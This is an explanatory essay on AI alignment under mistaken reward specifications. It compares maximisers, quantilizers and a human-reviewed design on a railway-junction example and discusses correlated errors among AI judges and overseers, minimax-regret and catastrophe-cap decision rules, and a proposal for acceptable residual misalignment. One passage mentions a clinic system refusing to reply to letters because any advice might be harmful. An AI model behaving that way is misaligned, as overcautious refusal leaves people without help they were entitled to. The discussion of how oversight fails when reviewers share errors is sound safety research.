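Robotics has a precedent for this. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested systems that learn from a teacher's choices between two short clips of behaviour. They simulated the teachers because nobody can look up a real person's true reward function. One teacher always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Each of the others differed from it in one way, such as answering wrongly 10% of the time or giving more weight to the end of a clip. The researchers then divided the true reward each system earned by the reward earned after training directly on the true reward function.

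Both learning methods did fairly well with correct answers and often badly with wrong ones. Some departures from the ideal teacher helped, though. On a difficult four-legged walking task, teachers who skipped poor pairs or called close ones equal were more helpful than the teacher who always picked a winner.

The procedure measures true value because other measures can lead to a different conclusion. In simulations from *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the best methods for handling flipped labels cut the average relative error in the estimated preferences from 0.63 with ordinary DPO to below 0.40. But all the methods had nearly the same error in the direction of those preferences. The direction determines how a system ranks answers, so a system that only needs the ranking would have gained almost nothing.

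### Four designs at the junction

The railway junction used by Cross and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. People value the outcome at 0.9 if neither train turns, 0.7 if only the second turns, 0.4 if only the first turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. The clerk might again score the crash at 1.0 in the system's table, or he might swap the top two scores, giving 0.9 to turning only the second train and 0.7 to turning neither.

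Besides the maximiser, the comparison includes a quantilizer with $q = 1/2$ and a uniform base distribution, which picks between the two highest-scoring options with equal probability. A third design ignores the table and picks one of the four options at random. The deferring maximiser proposes its highest-scoring option to a reviewer, who means to approve only the option that is truly best but gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. If she vetoes the proposal, the system takes the second-highest-scoring option without asking again.

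| Design | Correct input | Crash scored 1.0 | Top two options swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 0.90 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 1/2$ | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Deferring maximiser | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

For example, when the table overrates the crash, the deferring system proposes it. The reviewer stops it 80% of the time, and the system then lets both trains go straight, so the average is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

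The ranking of the designs depends on the mistake. The maximiser is the best of the four with correct input, the worst when the crash has the wrong score, and third after the swap. The number of wrong entries is a poor guide to these results, since the maximiser ranks lower with one wrong entry for the crash than with two in the swap. The swap doesn't affect the quantilizer, because the same two options remain in the top half.

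Experiments with language models also give different results for different mistakes. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), researchers systematically shifted the ratings used to train reward models. The models scored between 81% and 85% on a standard test, versus 84% with clean ratings. Randomly corrupting a quarter of the ratings lowered the score only to 80%. But *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports that systems trained to combine the scores of several AI judges coped with some random noise and struggled with systematic bias. The results probably differ because shifting all the ratings preserves their order, so it does less harm to a system that ranks answers than to one that has to predict the ratings themselves.

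Forgiving designs also lose value when the table is correct. Review loses 0.04, because the reviewer sometimes vetoes the best option, and quantilizing loses 0.10. Whether forgiveness is worth the loss depends on how common mistakes are. If the overrated crash is the only possible mistake, the deferring design has the higher average once the chance of that mistake exceeds about 5%. If the swap is the only possible mistake, its chance has to exceed 20%.

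*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* describes a similar drawback in learning from ratings. In one comparison, methods that assumed some labels were wrong had relative errors of 0.25 to 0.72, while an approach without that assumption had an error of 0.16, apparently because the labels were clean.

### Why the quantilizer does worse than chance

The quantilizer scores 0.45 with the overrated crash, below the 0.50 for random choice, even though it is meant to limit damage. With $q = 1/2$, a quantilizer can make an option up to twice as likely as under the base distribution, and here the chance of the overrated crash doubles from 25% to 50%. The other 50% goes to the best option, but this doesn't quite make up for the extra crashes.

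The fault is mainly in the base distribution. A uniform distribution crashes the trains a quarter of the time, so nobody should trust it. Suppose the quantilizer instead imitates a signaller who lets both trains go straight 50% of the time, turns only the second train 40% of the time, turns only the first train 9.9% of the time, and causes a crash 0.1% of the time. When the crash is overrated, this quantilizer causes one only 0.2% of the time, and its average value is about 0.90.

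However, the swap does more harm with this base distribution. Turning only the second train now has the top score and 40% of the base probability, so it fills most of the top half, and the average falls to 0.74. A better base distribution protects the trains from rare disasters but can make the quantilizer more sensitive to a misjudgement between ordinary options.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

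The deferring design does well in the table because the reviewer's errors are independent of the clerk's. If she instead checked proposals against the clerk's table, she would see a score of 1.0 for the crash and approve it every time, and the design's value would fall from 0.72 to 0, the same as the maximiser's. If she still pressed the wrong button 20% of the time, the value would be 0.18, because only her slips would prevent the crash.

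If the reviewer shares the clerk's mistake more than 37.5% of the time, the deferring design does worse than the quantilizer in the overrated-crash case. How well she works as a safeguard depends on how often she shares the clerk's mistake as well as on her overall accuracy. A reviewer who errs 5% of the time but shares the clerk's mistake in half of cases gives an average of 0.43, compared with 0.72 for one who errs 20% of the time but never shares it.

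Dung and Mai (2025) make the same point about whole safety techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10%. Dung and Mai therefore think researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

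Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as deceptive behaviour that emerges early in training. Learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings and weak-to-strong generalisation shared almost all their weaknesses. These three are also the cheapest to use. Two techniques with few of the listed weaknesses would make systems much less capable or much more expensive, a drawback that safety researchers call a safety tax. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and they judged the weaknesses by argument instead of measuring them.

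Measurements exist for AI systems that judge other systems' answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

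where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset it was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, when independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

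Human annotators were worth about four to six independent votes on the same datasets, so people share errors too, though less often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a larger difference in forecasting, where the errors of three leading AI models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate their shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models and found that, on one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected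 by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that people may come to rely on AI oversight just as the models' errors become more similar.

Suppose two reviewers must both approve a proposal at the junction, and each wrongly approves 20% of proposed crashes. If their errors are independent, both approve 4% of proposed crashes. With the correlation Kohli measured, both approve about 10%. The second reviewer still helps, but a developer who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by more than half.

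### Choosing when the odds are unknown

A developer who knew the probability of each mistake could choose the design with the highest average value. Suppose she guesses that the table is correct 90% of the time, that the top two scores are swapped 7% of the time, and that the crash is overrated 3% of the time. In a third of the cases where the crash is overrated, the reviewer shares the mistake and always approves it. The maximiser then has the highest average value, at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for the deferring design. But the deferring design moves ahead if the chance of an overrated crash that the reviewer doesn't share rises from 2% to 4%, and a developer is unlikely to know such probabilities to within two percentage points.

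She could instead prepare for the worst case and choose the design whose lowest value is highest. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each design with the best alternative in the same circumstances. If $V(D,i)$ is the value of design $D$ in case $i$, the rule chooses the design that solves

$$\min_D \max_i \Big(\max_{D'} V(D',i) - V(D,i)\Big)$$

Regret here means the shortfall from the best of the four designs, not from the best outcome. With correct input, an overrated crash, a swap, and an overrated crash that the reviewer approves as the four cases, the rules disagree:

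| Design | Average value under her guess | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 0.86 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 1/2$ | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Deferring maximiser | 0.85 | 0 | 0.50 |

The maximiser ranks first under expected loss, random choice under worst-case planning, and the quantilizer under minimax regret. Random choice is hard to justify, since it crashes a quarter of the trains even when nobody has made a mistake. Worst-case planning doesn't count how much better the other designs do in every other case.

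In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) object to worst-case planning because it leads to overly conservative behaviour when the true reward function is uncertain. Their objection applies to the clinic system that stopped replying to letters because any advice might be harmful. If patients wanted detailed replies, sending nothing could score up to 8 points below the best choice. A short reply would score at most 6 points below the best choice under any of the three objectives, so it is the better choice by minimax regret.

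Minimax regret also gives a guarantee without probabilities. If the chosen policy's largest regret is $\delta$, no alternative can do better by more than $\delta$, whichever case is real. Regan and Boutilier also use the calculation to choose questions, asking the user about rewards where an answer could reduce the largest regret. *Restless and Uncertain* (2021) proves that a reward maximiser's largest regret can exceed that of the best hedging policy by any amount.

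Minimax regret works especially well when successes score far higher than failures. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) describes five policies that average 80 points and a sixth that averages 75. Maximising the average selects one of the five, which fails in some circumstances, even though the sixth is reliable. If the gap between success and failure is large enough compared with the differences between successes, minimax regret always finds a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible.

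It can improve training too. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents played simple games in which pursuing a proxy goal nearly always led to the same behaviour as pursuing the true goal. In one game, the two goals led to different behaviour in only 1% of the training levels. Agents trained on randomly chosen levels learned the proxy goal, while agents trained on levels chosen for high regret learned the true goal. However, this training measures regret by the true goal, so it helps when an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward function, but not when a person writes down the wrong reward function.

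Minimax regret also has a weakness, because it treats a missed benefit and an equally large harm as the same. At the clinic, it recommends the short reply, which does 5 points of damage if advice by letter is harmful. A developer who objects to this could measure each design against the status quo, one of the options in *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023). At the junction, the status quo is the cautious signaller who always turns the second train, for a value of 0.7. Only the deferring design beats him in all three columns of the first table, and it does so by at least 0.02. If the reviewer might share the mistake about the crash, none of the four designs is always at least as good as the signaller, so this rule recommends keeping him.

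Under a cap on catastrophic loss, the developer first rejects any design whose chance of a crash is above some limit, then chooses the one with the lowest expected loss among the rest. Under her guess, the chance of a crash is 3% for the maximiser, 1.5% for the quantilizer, 1.4% for the deferring design and 25% for random choice. With a limit of 0.1%, she would reject all four. The quantilizer based on the careful signaller would pass easily, and so would a mechanical lock that prevents both switches from turning at once, whatever the table contains or the reviewer decides.

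A cap seems the best starting point when one outcome is far worse than the others and people can identify it in advance. It still requires an estimate of how often the catastrophe could happen, and someone has to decide what rate is acceptable.

### Which failures are acceptable?

In *Acceptable Misalignment*, a proposal from robotics, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) address that decision. They ask which remaining failures society could accept, rather than aiming for the best possible alignment. Their proposal is for robots that keep learning after people start to use them, so designers can't foresee everything the robots will do.

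They argue that full alignment is impossible for four reasons. Whoever chooses a robot's values may not represent everyone. Those values may be too vague or may conflict. People's values change. Engineers may be unable to teach a machine all the exceptions. Some failures will therefore remain, and better alignment doesn't guarantee they will be acceptable, because even a closely aligned robot may learn something intolerable.

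Van Lier and colleagues compare this with building a playground. Children will fall, so the builders use soft ground and low climbing frames. In their view, the remaining risk is acceptable if it meets three conditions:

- It is limited, taking into account how likely and severe the harm is, whether it can be reversed, and how many people are exposed.
- It is justified to the people who bear it, who may not be the ones who benefit.
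- The judgement can be modified when circumstances change, as when hotter summers make playground equipment burn children.

Van Lier and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the remaining risk acceptable, but doesn't fully specify how.

The argument for impossibility shows only that nobody can rule out failure, since a group *may* choose the wrong values. It doesn't show that failure is certain. The weaker claim is enough for the proposal, because a designer who can't rule out failure already has a reason to limit the damage.

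The junction example supports the claim that closer alignment isn't always more acceptable, at least if closeness means the share of correct entries. The clerk's table has one wrong entry and leads a maximiser to disaster. A table with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has no correct entries but leads it to the best outcome. If closeness instead means small errors in every score, better alignment does limit the maximiser's loss, so the choice between improving alignment and limiting failures is less stark than the proposal suggests.

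The first condition also needs a numerical limit. Van Lier and colleagues write that a low probability doesn't make catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. Taken literally, this would rule out every railway, since no signalling system reduces the chance of a fatal collision to zero. A more workable reading is that catastrophic harms need a much stricter limit than repairable ones, which amounts to a cap. The proposal would have groups of experts and affected people set the limit, but they could also all make the same mistake.

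The condition about justification addresses fairness, which the tables don't measure. If the system often turns the second train, the same passengers may be late every day, and an average value of 0.7 doesn't show whether that is fair to them. The condition about modifiable judgements is useful for delays, which a railway can correct the following week, but it does little for the passengers in the first crash.

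Van Lier and colleagues would introduce robots in stages, starting in organisations that can supervise them and moving to private homes later. Developers would still align the robot as far as reasonably possible at each stage, so the limits on deployment would supplement alignment rather than replace it. The proposal depends on dangerous behaviour appearing while the robot is closely supervised. The researchers leave open how it would apply to systems based on language models.

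### What the junction leaves out

The first table uses the same true preferences throughout, which favours designs that ignore their input, like the cautious signaller. A fuller comparison would repeat the calculation for several sets of true preferences.

Some designs also look worse with four options than they would in a yard with more. If there were 1,024 settings and only one caused a crash, the quantilizer with a uniform base distribution would choose an overrated crash about 0.2% of the time instead of 50%.

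The deferring design is riskier over repeated decisions. If the wrong score stays in the table and the reviewer errs independently each time, she has an 89% chance of approving at least one crash in ten proposals. The system would have to learn from her vetoes to avoid this. But a real reviewer would probably notice a proposed crash more easily than a small delay. If she missed only 1% of crashes, the design's value for a single decision with the overrated crash would rise from 0.72 to 0.89.

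The model also assumes that the system doesn't try to influence the reviewer, and that the developer has thought of every relevant mistake. A second team could test the designs on mistakes that the designers haven't seen. This would work best if the team's training and experience differed from the designers', since people who think alike are likely to overlook the same things.
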